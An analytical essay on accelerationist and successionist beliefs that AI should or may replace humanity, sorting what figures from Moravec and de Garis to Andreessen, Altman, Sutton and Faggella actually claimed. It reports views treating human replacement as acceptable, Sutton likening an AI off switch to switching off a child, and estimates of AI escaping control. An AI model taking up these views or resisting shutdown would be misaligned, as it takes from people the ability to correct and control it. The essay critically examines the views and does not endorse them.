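# The belief that building superintelligence is a moral or evolutionary duty, and the case against it

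## What accelerationists and successionists believe, and where the ideas came from

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Some technology founders, investors and AI researchers believe that humanity ought to build such a system quickly, and a smaller number believe that it would be right for machines of this kind to replace us. The first belief is a form of accelerationism, the view that people should speed up technological development rather than restrain it. The second is successionism, the view that it would be acceptable, good or required for AI to replace humanity as the dominant intelligence. Some people hold both views, but many hold only one, and much of the dispute comes from treating them as the same.

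Critics of both views usually rely on two other terms, alignment and existential risk. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its makers or humanity intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects even if people survive. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI labs to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That May, leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement warning of extinction from AI. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, presents the accelerationist movement as a reaction to this mood, in which technologists worried publicly about their own work before it had done any demonstrable harm.

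### Four claims that people run together

When somebody says that AI is "the next step in evolution", they may mean any of these:

1. Prediction: machines will succeed us as the dominant intelligence.
2. Permission: it would be acceptable if they did.
3. Desirability: it would be good if they did, better than a future in which humans stay in charge.
4. Duty: we must bring it about, or at least must not hinder it.

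Each claim needs a premise that the previous one does not supply. Someone can predict that machines will replace humanity without wanting it to happen, just as an epidemiologist can forecast a bad flu season without wanting one. A person may also think it permissible for humanity to dwindle and leave the world to machines, as it is permissible for a couple to have no children, without thinking that future would be better. And many things would be good even though nobody is obliged to make them, so a successionist who claims we have a duty to build a successor has to say whether we owe it to the machines themselves, to evolution, to the universe, or to the total amount of well-being.

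The prediction that machines will succeed us can even weaken the case for a duty to build them. If it will happen whatever anyone does, people have little obligation left, except perhaps to speed it up or stay out of the way.

Some arguments for a duty to build superintelligence do not call for it to replace humans. Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, writes in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that effective accelerationists regard full speed as "the only ethical choice". She also describes the investor Marc Andreessen as arguing that people who put guardrails on AI are no better than murderers, since they delay machines that could save lives. That argument is about human lives, and someone can accept all of it and expect humans to remain in charge for good. So when a founder speaks of a moral obligation, it matters what he thinks we are obliged to build and who is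 supposed to benefit.

### Where the camps stand

Techno-optimists expect humans to gain. Andreessen, who co-created the first widely used web browser, is the clearest example. In *The no-human future*, the philosopher Vincent Lê (2026) quotes Andreessen's 2023 manifesto, in which he calls the combination of technology and markets perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is". Andreessen wants acceleration because he thinks the machines will work for us, and he makes none of the four claims in that passage.

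Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is harder to place. The movement began on Twitter in 2022 and bases its case for acceleration on thermodynamics and free markets. Its founders wrote in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", which is roughly the permission claim. They added that parts of the movement are "post-humanists", who think that consciousness must move into non-biological bodies to reach the stars and that working directly on this move is among the best things to do. The permission claim is therefore one of the movement's tenets, while only some members hold the desirability claim. The founders also speak of following the "will of the universe", which sounds like a duty, though they call it an aim.

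An e/acc need not want humans gone. Bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, complained that people thought the movement opposed alignment research, which he considers valuable "reliability engineering", as quoted in The New Atlantis. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* argues that believing a mind can run on silicon does not commit anyone to favouring an AI that kills everyone, and Beff Jezos, the movement's best-known founder, has himself said that a world with less consciousness would be worth less. The commenter thinks the real disagreement is over whether markets make AI systems behave well without anyone steering. This defence answers the charge that e/accs want a massacre, but it is weaker against the charge that they accept replacement, because a world with far more consciousness, all of it in machines, would also meet Jezos's standard.

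*Make Yourself Human Again*, a November 2023 essay in Palladium, describes two groups of accelerationists, based on what they said when its author asked them directly about AI replacing humans. The "naive optimists" said that technology had always been good and that AI would be the best of it, and did not seem curious about how anyone would control it. The "honest extinctionists" accepted that AI would take over humanity's niche and said we should get on with it. The essay also describes a third type, the employee of a big AI lab who thinks the work will probably kill everyone but continues for lack of a better idea. That person accepts the prediction but none of the other three claims. One essayist's conversations can't show how common each view was, but they do show that people who shared the accelerationist label disagreed about whether humans would survive.

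A third camp, the transhumanists, wants to enhance humans with technology, up to and including merging with machines, while keeping some human continuity. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes a 2006 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which the reader has just turned 170 and feels stronger than ever. The appeal is that the reader is still the same person. The founders of e/acc distinguish themselves from this camp. In their notes, they call it "awfully anthropocentric" to treat transhumanism as the only moral path forward, and they expect later generations to see that view as we see the belief that the sun circles the earth.

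Hugo de Garis (2001), in *The Artilect War*, thought the compromise was unstable. De Garis is an Australian-born researcher who spent his career trying to build artificial brains, and he calls a godlike machine intellect an "artilect". He estimated that engineered matter the size of a grain of sugar could have trillions of times the computing capacity of a human brain. If a mother added such a grain to her baby, only about a trillionth of the child's mind would be spent on human thoughts, and he called the result an "artilect in human disguise". The number is speculative, but the worry doesn't depend on it, because any merger in which the machine part does nearly all the thinking raises the question of whether the human lived on or a machine took over.

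Successionists believe that replacing humanity with AI is itself desirable or a duty, and de Garis is one of the earliest clear cases. He also shows that a person can favour succession without favouring speed. "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist," he wrote, meaning that he wanted artilects built even at the risk that they exterminate us. But publicly he sided with the Terrans, who would forbid building them. He said he had written the book to raise the alarm, so that humanity could stop people like himself if most people chose to.

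### Moravec, the extropians and de Garis

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the prediction its modern form. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) described a "postbiological" world in which humanity has lost its place to "its own artificial progeny". He argued that humans inherit both genes and culture, which is stored in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture changes much faster than genes, and printing sped it up further. It has always needed human bodies to keep it going, but machines do more of that work every year. Moravec wrote that our DNA "will find itself out of a job" once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, because culture can then pass from machine to machine without us.

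Most of this is forecast, with a mild recommendation at the end. Moravec borrows Richard Dawkins's picture of evolution as a blind watchmaker and says that humans, who have acquired partial sight, should use it to nudge the watchmaker towards seeing better. The title of Brad Leithauser's review, *No Loyalty to DNA*, captures the book's attitude. Moravec is not hostile to human beings, but he attaches no special importance to what they are made of.

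Moravec did not imagine robots slaughtering humans. In a 1994 talk, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he described four generations of robots, from reptile-level machines in 2000–2010 to human-level ones in 2030–2040, with computing power rising from 1,000 to 30 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Humanity would then have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself, depending on one's point of view. The writer Daniel Faggella now uses "worthy successor" for an AI valuable enough that humanity should want it to inherit the future. In the meantime, Moravec expected humans to enjoy a pleasant retirement. They would keep the vote, tax the robot companies and lower the pension age towards birth. The robots would be built to enjoy serving, with something like the whole body of corporate law wired into their characters. He accepted that an occasional robot with superhuman intelligence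 might go rogue, and proposed that law-abiding robots police it. The retirement depends entirely on successfully building robots that behave this way, which is the problem people now call alignment.

These ideas circulated among the extropians, strongly libertarian technology enthusiasts who discussed mind uploading, nanotechnology and space settlement on mailing lists in the 1990s. Hal Finney's *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, posted to one of those lists in August 1997, summarized a magazine interview with de Garis and compared his views with Moravec's. Both men expected the new minds to leave for space. Moravec thought they would leave the earth alone for some time, while de Garis expected the Terrans to try to destroy the Cosmists. Finney remarked in passing that the machines are "arguably our replacements". In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a writer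 who took part in the extropian discussions says that e/acc is really about the same things.

De Garis had already put the duty claim in print by then. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), written in 1989, he set aside obedient machines as irrelevant and worried about a machine that could rebuild itself by trial and error, keeping whatever worked. No human could follow the changes, so no human could be sure that the machine would keep any sympathy for us that its designers had built in. He considered a worldwide ban, then asked whether it should last forever. He asked whether one could not argue that mankind has "the moral duty to initiate the next major phase in evolution", and that refusing would be a crime on a cosmic scale. He imagined two political factions forming around the answers.

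By 2001 de Garis had decided that never building artilects would be a "cosmic tragedy". To defend this view, he imagined an alien visiting the earth three billion years ago and altering the DNA of every bacterium so that many-celled life could never arise, which would mean no plants, no animals and no Beethoven. He concedes that the rise of many-celled creatures, which ate bacteria in vast numbers, was "no picnic for the bacteria", but says that preventing it would surely have been a loss. The story makes it plausible that a successor could be worth having. But bacteria had no plans or children to grieve over, and the people telling the story are descended from the winners, so it doesn't explain why the losing side should consent.

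These ideas were all written down decades before e/acc existed, without any appeal to thermodynamics. De Garis based the duty to build an artilect (artificial intellect) on evolution and on the artilect's own worth, which his Cosmists put at a trillion trillion human beings.

### Nick Land and the inhuman version

The cultural theorist Benjamin Noys, an opponent of the idea, coined the word "accelerationism" in 2010 for a strain of French post-Marxist thought that hoped to get beyond capitalism by intensifying it. An introduction published by e-flux describes this as crashing through the barrier that capital sets to itself. Some on the left later adopted the label for using technology to move past capitalism. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) considers that movement largely spent. Security agencies also use the word for neo-Nazis who commit terror attacks to bring on a race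 war, a meaning unrelated to AI.

Nick Land, an English philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick, is the central figure in the tradition. Lê outlines his career. Land began as an enemy of capitalism, but by about 1993 he had concluded that its technology would do more than any uprising to cure human beings of the belief that reality revolves around them. In 1995 he and the "cyberfeminist" Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a collective that mixed philosophy, fiction, computing and the occult. In the late 1990s he resigned his post, suffered a kind of breakdown and dropped out of public view. He later moved to Shanghai and re-emerged as a leading voice of the anti-democratic "neo-reactionary" right.

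Land's main idea is that capitalism already is an artificial intelligence. In Palladium's account of his view, markets, corporate planning and engineering are how an inhuman economy processes information, and that economy runs on human brains for now but will stop using them when something cheaper is available. In his mid-1990s essay "Meltdown", he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near future". When the Palladium writer told him that the system should keep serving human purposes, Land politely called him a monkey socialist.

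The optimists kept much of this. E/acc's founders credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence and look forward to a "technocapital singularity", and Andreessen put him on a list of "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism". But they changed who gains. In Andreessen's account the machine works for us, and e/acc's founders promise in their notes a larger and smarter civilisation that goes on producing "utility". Land promises humans nothing, and Science and Culture Today quotes Lê's judgement that the prospect is "something joyous" for Land. A blogger at Philosophy for Life draws a similar contrast with the Californian transhumanists, who worship intelligence, whereas Land seems to him to hate the human condition. E/acc also asks more of people, who are supposed to found companies and fight regulation. In Land's scheme capital does the work, and on Lê's reading people need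 only get out of the way. This is the weakest form of the duty claim, because it only asks people not to hinder something that Land believes nobody could stop anyway.

Land's view of later accelerationists is less clear. Lê thinks most of them have misunderstood him, which could be true even if Land has expressed support for e/acc, as Wikipedia's article *Effective accelerationism* reports.

### The Twitter movement and its founder

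In May 2022 a Twitter account called Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, announced "effective accelerationism" as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into the dangers of AI. According to Wikipedia, the earliest known reference to effective accelerationism is in a newsletter published that month by four pseudonymous authors, including Jezos and Bayeslord. Lê credits only those two.

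In a live audio discussion, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos said he had worked in physics and had a "cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent". He said a physical account of life had pulled him out of the gloomy thought that the universe will run down and nothing matters. He then made anonymous accounts, met Bayeslord and a few others in Twitter's audio rooms, and bonded with them over mocking effective altruists and AI safety. The founders used the physics in their notes of July 2022 to argue that the universe favours whatever captures and uses up more energy.

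Venture capitalists and company founders, including Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their profiles. In December 2023 Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. A forensic laboratory at the University of Colorado Denver compared recordings of the two voices and confirmed that they matched. Forbes defended naming him as in the public interest. Fortune (2023) reported that month that Verdon was the founder of Extropic, an AI hardware start-up then working in secret, so readers of his notes now knew that he had a business in the field he wanted to accelerate.

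### What kinds of evidence there are

The first kind of evidence is people's own statements, which are plentiful. They can establish what a person said and, read closely, which of the four claims he was making. They are weaker evidence that he meant it. Jezos has admitted that his launch announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", and de Garis said openly that he was Terran in public and Cosmist in private, so what a founder says on a podcast may not be what he believes.

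Surveys can in principle show how common a belief is, provided that they ask about one claim at a time. De Garis's own polls are poor evidence. He used to end his lectures with a vote on whether humanity should build artilects "despite the risk" that they might wipe us out, and he expected about one in ten to say yes. In a 2008 paper, also called *The Artilect War*, he reports splits of around 50/50, 60/40 or 40/60. But he gives no head counts, and the voters had chosen to attend his lecture and had just heard it. They could also vote yes because they thought the benefits justified the risk, without believing that replacement would be good or that anyone has a duty to bring it about.

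Investments, donations and lobbying show who has influence and in which direction they push, but they are ambiguous evidence of motive. White points out that these philosophies all happen to benefit their holders financially, and asks where the former billionaires are who lost their fortunes by following their principles. The question is fair, though people can profit from a belief and still hold it sincerely. Cases where people give something up to act on the belief are stronger evidence of sincerity.

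Arguments from physics, evolution and moral philosophy have to be tested differently, by checking whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them. The number of engineers who accept an argument for a duty doesn't affect whether it is sound. Experiments on AI systems can check some of the premises, such as whether a system keeps the values its makers tried to give it, or how it acts when its goals conflict with theirs. The results are relevant to whether a successor would be good, as successionists often assume, and whether humans could stay in charge of it, as techno-optimists assume just as often.

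## What founders have said in manifestos, interviews and court

Critics who accuse technology founders of wanting AI to replace humanity usually quote a handful of remarks. Some come from signed essays, and others from interviews, posts or court testimony. One of the best known is a remark that Google co-founder Larry Page made to another guest at a party. Many of these remarks, read in full, support a weaker claim than the one critics make.

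### Larry Page and the party in 2015

Page argued about AI with Elon Musk at a party in 2015. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, described the argument in *Life 3.0* (2017) and called Page's outlook "digital utopianism". In Tegmark's account, Page held that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, a phrase the philosopher Émile Torres quotes in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026). Tegmark writes that Page also said things would almost certainly turn out well if we let digital minds be free and did not try to stop or enslave them.

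If that wording is right, Page both made the prediction and claimed that the outcome was desirable. He also came close to asserting a duty not to hinder, since enslaving somebody wrongs them. But he did not say that humans would disappear, and someone could agree with all of this and still expect people and digital minds to share the future. Torres also attributes a harsher thought to him, that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources "and the best would win". Those words are New York Times reporters' paraphrase of Page, from their reconstruction of the party.

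Musk gave his version under oath on 28 April 2026, the first day of his testimony in a lawsuit against OpenAI, the ChatGPT maker he had helped to found. According to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026), he told the jury that Page had predicted a utopia, had seemed not to take the risks seriously, and had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over the digital life of the future. Musk said OpenAI exists because of that insult.

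Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species. Opponents of factory farming accuse meat eaters of it without wanting animals to replace humans. So even if Musk accurately remembers Page calling him a speciesist, the insult shows only that Page thought being human was a poor reason for special treatment. Tegmark's book is the source for Page's view that digital life is a desirable next step.

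Musk also stood to gain if the jury saw him as the founder who had cared about safety, because he was seeking more than $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft and owned a rival AI company, xAI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* describes the cross-examination, in which OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, implied that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge. Savitt asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that his 2015 meeting with President Obama was about AI safety. Someone other than Musk has told the Page story, since Tegmark published it seven years before Musk sued.

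Tegmark is not an independent witness, though. SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0* describes Musk as Tegmark's personal friend, an adviser to his institute and a large donor to it. The story may still be true, but the two accounts corroborate each other less than two strangers' accounts would.

The jury found for OpenAI on 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, because Musk had waited too long to sue, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not decide whether his account of OpenAI's origins was true, and the judge had made clear early on that she didn't want the trial to become a debate about the dangers of AI.

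Page did not respond to the Wall Street Journal's request for comment. In 2012 he personally recruited Ray Kurzweil, the futurist best known for predicting that humans will merge with machines, to work at Google. That is consistent with the story but does not prove it, since an employer need not share an employee's philosophy. Page probably did defend digital life and call Musk a speciesist, but the sentence about cosmic evolution should not be quoted as if he wrote it.

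### Elon Musk, who predicts what he fears

In 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but that this was unfortunately looking increasingly probable. A bootloader is the small program that runs first when a computer starts. It loads the operating system, hands over control and then has no further function. Musk repeated the forecast in 2025.

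This is the prediction claim, and in 2014 Musk plainly regretted what he was predicting. He told the Oakland jury that AI "could kill us all" and that he wanted a future like the one in *Star Trek* rather than *The Terminator*. He also said the purpose of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, was AI safety through "AI-human symbiosis", which puts him near the transhumanists. Torres nevertheless counts him among the believers in "digital eschatology", Torres's term for the view that digital beings will dominate the future and should. Torres's evidence is Musk's claim that biological intelligence will soon be less than 1 percent of all the intelligence on Earth, which supports the prediction that digital beings will dominate but not the view that they should.

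His conduct is harder to reconcile with his fears. He argued in court that the people building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as humans across the board, should not have to produce financial returns, but then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* reports that on 22 November 2026, after news of an AI-assisted proof of a famous mathematical conjecture, he posted that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" and welcomed his readers to the singularity. Building something that he says might kill everyone does not show that he is a successionist, since he could be a hypocrite or could think that it is safer in his hands than in anyone else's.

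### Two manifestos: Verdon and Andreessen

Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the Beff Jezos account, helped to write *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. The movement's lack of allegiance to biology implies only that moving beyond biological life is permissible, not that it is a duty. Verdon himself goes further, because the founders name "Beff" in a parenthesis in the text as one of the post-humanists. They also argue that if every species in our ancestry had been scared of "evolutionary forks from itself", human intelligence and civilisation would never have appeared.

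Yet much of the founders' advice is conditional. They say that clinging to the human form is counter-productive *if* one wants more intelligence in the universe, and that we should seek energy beyond the solar system *in order to* preserve life. These are instructions for reaching a goal, like telling someone to save money if he wants to retire early. To establish a duty, the founders would need to show that everybody ought to share the goal, and the closest they come is their talk of following the "will of the universe". They also describe the document as "quickly put together" notes, so it would be unfair to put much weight on any single phrase.

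Marc Andreessen published a more polished text, the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", on 16 October 2023 on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, it has roughly 108 statements in 15 parts and ends with a list of 56 "patron saints". 404 Media pointed out that Andreessen linked to two of e/acc's anonymous leaders, had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle and echoed the movement's language about a struggle between accelerationists and "decels". Nick Land is also among the patron saints, though Andreessen does not necessarily share all of their views.

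The rest of the manifesto makes that reading implausible. Jones (2023), in Fortune, quotes Andreessen as saying that the human population could easily grow to 50 billion, and far beyond that on other planets. She also quotes his line that humans are "the apex predator; the lightning works for us." Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes a passage in which he looks forward to what medicine could achieve with "joined human and machine intelligence". If he expected machines to replace humans, he would have little reason to plan for 50 billion people. His list of saints is evidence of whom he admires, but Land, who thinks nothing human will survive, could not have endorsed much of what comes before it.

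Andreessen does assert a duty, but he thinks we owe it to human beings. He puts it more harshly than anyone else discussed here, calling deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His firm still promotes his manifesto, and on 1 January 2026 reposted the conversation about it that Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) recorded when it first appeared.

### Sam Altman and the merge

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicts that superhuman AI will arrive unless we destroy ourselves first, because he thinks that scientific advances eventually happen unless the laws of physics prevent them. He supposes that humans and AI would both want to be the dominant species. Since only one of them can be, they would come into conflict unless they became one team. He therefore calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". It could involve electrodes in the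 brain, or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. If we don't work out how to merge, he writes, we may serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution.

Altman's argument for merging appeals to human self-interest. He expects humans to fare worse otherwise, and he doesn't suggest that we owe it to the machines or to the universe. The argument is weak where he supposes that a superhuman AI would want to be dominant, because he gives no evidence for this. Even if it did, merging might protect only the people who had merged. He also doesn't call for speed. He ends the essay by asking the world to take the matter much more seriously, because worldwide coordination is necessary and takes a long time.

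In the essay, the merge is Altman's best case, and he hopes it will keep humans from fading away. Torres misreads this, writing that on Altman's own account the best case is that humans will be enslaved and then eliminated. Torres makes a stronger argument about uploading elsewhere in the same article. Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that in the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge we upload our brains to the cloud, and that he would love this. He has since signed up with a company called Nectome in the hope of having it done after his death. Torres argues that an uploaded mind would belong to a new species, because it would have no body, would never age and could share its memories with other minds. If so, the merge is another way of replacing humanity. De Garis raised the same difficulty about mergers, and Altman does not resolve it in his essay.

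His more recent words are more reassuring. On 1 May 2026 he posted that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them". Torres thinks he wrote this to calm people frightened by layoffs, which is possible, though he may also have changed his mind since 2017. The post doesn't contradict the old prediction, because someone can want to build tools and still expect the entities to arrive. Another of his posts, "you cannot outaccelerate me", is a boast about speed in e/acc's vocabulary. It doesn't show that he endorses e/acc, because a person could make the same boast whatever future he hoped for.

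### Peter Thiel's hesitation

The evidence about Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, is mostly his hesitation in a June 2025 podcast interview with Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist. Complex's *Peter Thiel Hesitates When Asked if the Human Race Should Survive* describes the exchange. Douthat brought up enthusiasts who see AI as a step towards a "successor species" or a merger of mind and machine, and said Thiel would surely prefer the human race to endure. Thiel didn't answer right away. Douthat remarked on the delay and asked him directly whether the human race should survive. Thiel said yes, then added that he also wanted radical solutions to our problems, and described the transhumanist ideal of exchanging a natural body for an immortal one.

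Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love* asserts that during his silence Thiel was "genuinely weighing the intellectual merits of human extinction", but nobody can know that from a pause. Thiel explained that the question contained many others. For a transhumanist it does, because whether the human race "endures" depends on whether an immortal with a rebuilt body counts as part of it. Most people would still have said yes at once, and Thiel's delay suggests that he doesn't think the survival of humans as they are now is obviously the goal. The delay is too little evidence to attribute any of the four claims to him. Earlier in the interview, he defended AI on ordinary human grounds, saying that without it society would be in almost total stagnation.

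### Richard Sutton and Daniel Faggella

Richard Sutton, now a co-founder of Oak Lab, speaks about succession more directly. He helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, and won a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for that work. In 2023 he urged people to prepare for the "inevitable succession" from humanity to AI without fearing it, and he has a four-step argument that it will happen.

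Sutton went beyond prediction in an interview with David A. Price for the Wall Street Journal. He compared wanting an off switch for AI to wanting a button that would turn off a misbehaving child. When Price asked about AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said that he saw nothing sacred in human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. He thought it would be all right for us to go if we really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. This is the permission claim with a condition attached, and Sutton didn't say that the condition had been met. He was answering a hypothetical question, not campaigning for the outcome, but he was speaking on the record to a national newspaper and had time to choose a softer answer.

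Price called people with this outlook "cheerful apocalyptics". Landymore's article about his essay, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, mixes three claims. The headline is about hoping for human extinction, which implies that it is desirable. The opening paragraph is about people who are "pretty okay" with being replaced, which implies only that replacement is permissible. A caption describes a belief that humanity should create AI lifeforms "at all cost", which makes creating them a duty. Sutton's remarks to the Journal fit only the second claim.

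Faggella does assert a duty. He has written that the moral aim of building AGI should be to create a worthy successor, so for him a machine that serves humans forever would be too modest a goal. But he opposes the current race between AI companies because he fears it will produce an unworthy successor, one that displaces us and has little value of its own. In this he resembles de Garis.

Faggella has also tried to gather an audience for the idea. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), which calls for "a new humanism" to stop the successionists from winning, covered the Worthy Successor symposium he held in September 2025. The article begins with a dissenter, the former congressman Brad Carson, saying he wants AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing". Faggella had held an earlier symposium that June at a mansion in San Francisco, where Wired reported about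 100 guests. He advertised the guest list as including AI founders and researchers from the top Western labs, though as host he had a reason to make the crowd sound important. People also go to such events out of curiosity or to argue, so the symposia show that Faggella could fill a room with people willing to discuss humanity's replacement as a practical matter, but not how many of them wanted it.

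### Alexandr Wang's rejection of a "handover"

Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the data-labelling company Scale AI, now leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, but he rejected succession outright in a long post on 22 November 2026. A few days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had said he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, with the help of the company's model Claude. Common Dreams described the proof as still unverified, but Wang treated it as settled and as a sign that machines no longer lack raw intelligence.

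Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that AI could soon automate AI research and then improve itself faster than people can follow. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as finding it hard to imagine that humanity could control a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He criticised a "lazy" assumption in the industry that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only remaining task is to make it safe. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote, and he asked for technology that gives all humans more agency. The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

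Wang therefore denies the permission claim and doubts the prediction on which Altman and Sutton rely. His position also matches what Meta, his employer, had already said. In a July 2025 letter, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised a "personal superintelligence" that would help each user pursue their own goals (reprinted in Silicon Valley Daily's *Zuckerberg Promotes Superintelligence at Meta*, 2025). He contrasted this with rivals who wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living "on a dole". He presented the plan as Meta's vision and as good for people, but did not claim that anyone had a moral duty to carry it out.

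Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that Wang's post did not say that Meta would slow down or stop, or that governments should make it do so. In his second post, Wang offered some evidence of restraint, saying that Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse model for months and that Zuckerberg had urged all labs to spend most of their computing power on serving customers rather than on self-improving AI. This goes beyond a statement of principle but falls far short of giving up a technology that Wang doubts anyone could control. His words are good evidence that he rejects a handover as a goal, but they do not show whether Meta's work makes one less likely.

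### Who asserts a duty

The table sorts the nine by the best available source for their words and by the strongest claim those words can support.

| Person | How we know | What the words support |
|---|---|---|
| Larry Page | Tegmark's book and Musk's testimony | Prediction and desirability, at second hand |
| Elon Musk | His own posts and sworn testimony | Prediction, with fear |
| Guillaume Verdon | Notes he co-wrote | Permission for the movement, desirability for himself |
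| Marc Andreessen | Signed manifesto | A duty to build AI for humans, with no succession |
| Sam Altman | Signed essay and posts | Prediction, with a merger as the hoped-for escape |
| Peter Thiel | Recorded interview | No clear claim; he says humanity should survive |
| Richard Sutton | His own posts and a newspaper interview | Prediction, and permission on a condition |
| Daniel Faggella | His own writing | Desirability and duty, without haste |
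| Alexandr Wang | His own posts | Rejection of permission |

Only Andreessen and Faggella clearly assert a duty in their own words, and they disagree about nearly everything else. Andreessen wants AI built quickly and expects people to benefit, while Faggella wants a successor to humanity and would rather wait for a good one. Verdon also asserts a duty if following the will of the universe counts as an obligation, and Page might if Tegmark's account is accurate. These statements give little support to the idea that the heads of the big AI companies think they have a duty to replace humanity. Altman and Musk, who run two of those companies, have made predictions but have not claimed a duty.

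Altman writes that the merge "probably cannot be stopped", but his own company is helping to bring it about. If readers believe him, they will see little point in asking him to justify that contribution. A founder who thinks succession is inevitable can keep building without having to argue that it would be good.

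## How common the belief is and why it appeals: surveys and studies of texts

Quotations from nine prominent people can't show how many engineers and investors agree with them. The two usual estimates are that 5 to 10 percent of people in AI would accept humans being replaced, and that believers are few but well placed. Both come from individuals who have talked to many AI researchers, not from surveys.

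### Where the estimates come from

People attribute the 5 to 10 percent figure to Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has worked on the risks of AI since 2012, but his written estimate is looser. Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, says that surprisingly many of the people he has met seem comfortable with wiping out humanity if that serves some other aim. He thinks more than 1 percent of AI developers feel this way, and "maybe as high as 10%". He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

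Critch's estimate covers a tenfold range. If he had talked to 300 people (he gives no exact number), it would mean between 3 and 30 of them. He doesn't report what he asked or how he classed the answers. His colleagues are also not a random sample. Someone known for working on extinction will hear more opinions about it than most people do, often from those who enjoy the argument, though others may keep an unpopular view from him. The estimate is decent evidence that some working AI developers hold the view, but poor evidence of how many do.

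It also mixes different beliefs. Critch defines successionism more harshly than most, as foreseeing that machines will drive humans extinct within our lifetimes and accepting it. He lists several routes to that attitude. Some people put their own or their tribe's goals ahead of humanity, and some never look past a short-term aim. Others think humanity is evil, would sacrifice it for a transhumanist future, have fallen in love with an AI companion, or regard AI systems as humanity's children. The list covers both a developer who doesn't care what happens after he gets rich and one who thinks a machine civilisation would be better than ours, though only the second holds the desirability claim.

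Separately from the estimate, Critch forecasts that 1 to 10 percent of *all humans* will knowingly tolerate an economy that gradually stops serving people, until they too are dead. He gives this process about a 50 percent chance of ending humanity, on top of a 35 percent chance that the first few human-level systems escape control and kill us. He thinks a small minority matters because the process would make that minority more powerful over time.

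Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and computer scientist at Microsoft, thought that few people held the belief but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces his remarks to David A. Price of the Wall Street Journal. Lanier had heard people at AI conferences say that having children makes a person excessively committed to the human species, and he said such sentiments were common in conversation at researchers' dinners and parties. A small number of believers could be enough to bring the subject up often. Price also calls the belief a niche position.

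A decade earlier, Lanier (2014) had complained about a related idea in *The Myth Of AI*. He described the richest and most influential subculture in technology as convinced that computers will inevitably become smarter and better than us and take over. This belief is mostly a prediction rather than a moral claim. Taken together, his remarks suggest that many technologists expect machines to take over and that far fewer think people ought to let them.

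The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed AI researchers about why they build something they fear. In a podcast episode that Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote up, Sun recalls a man who worried less about what happens to humans than about the possibility that "the monkeys are still running the show". She doesn't think this is a majority belief or even a common one in the AI labs, but she thinks it makes safety policy harder to advance.

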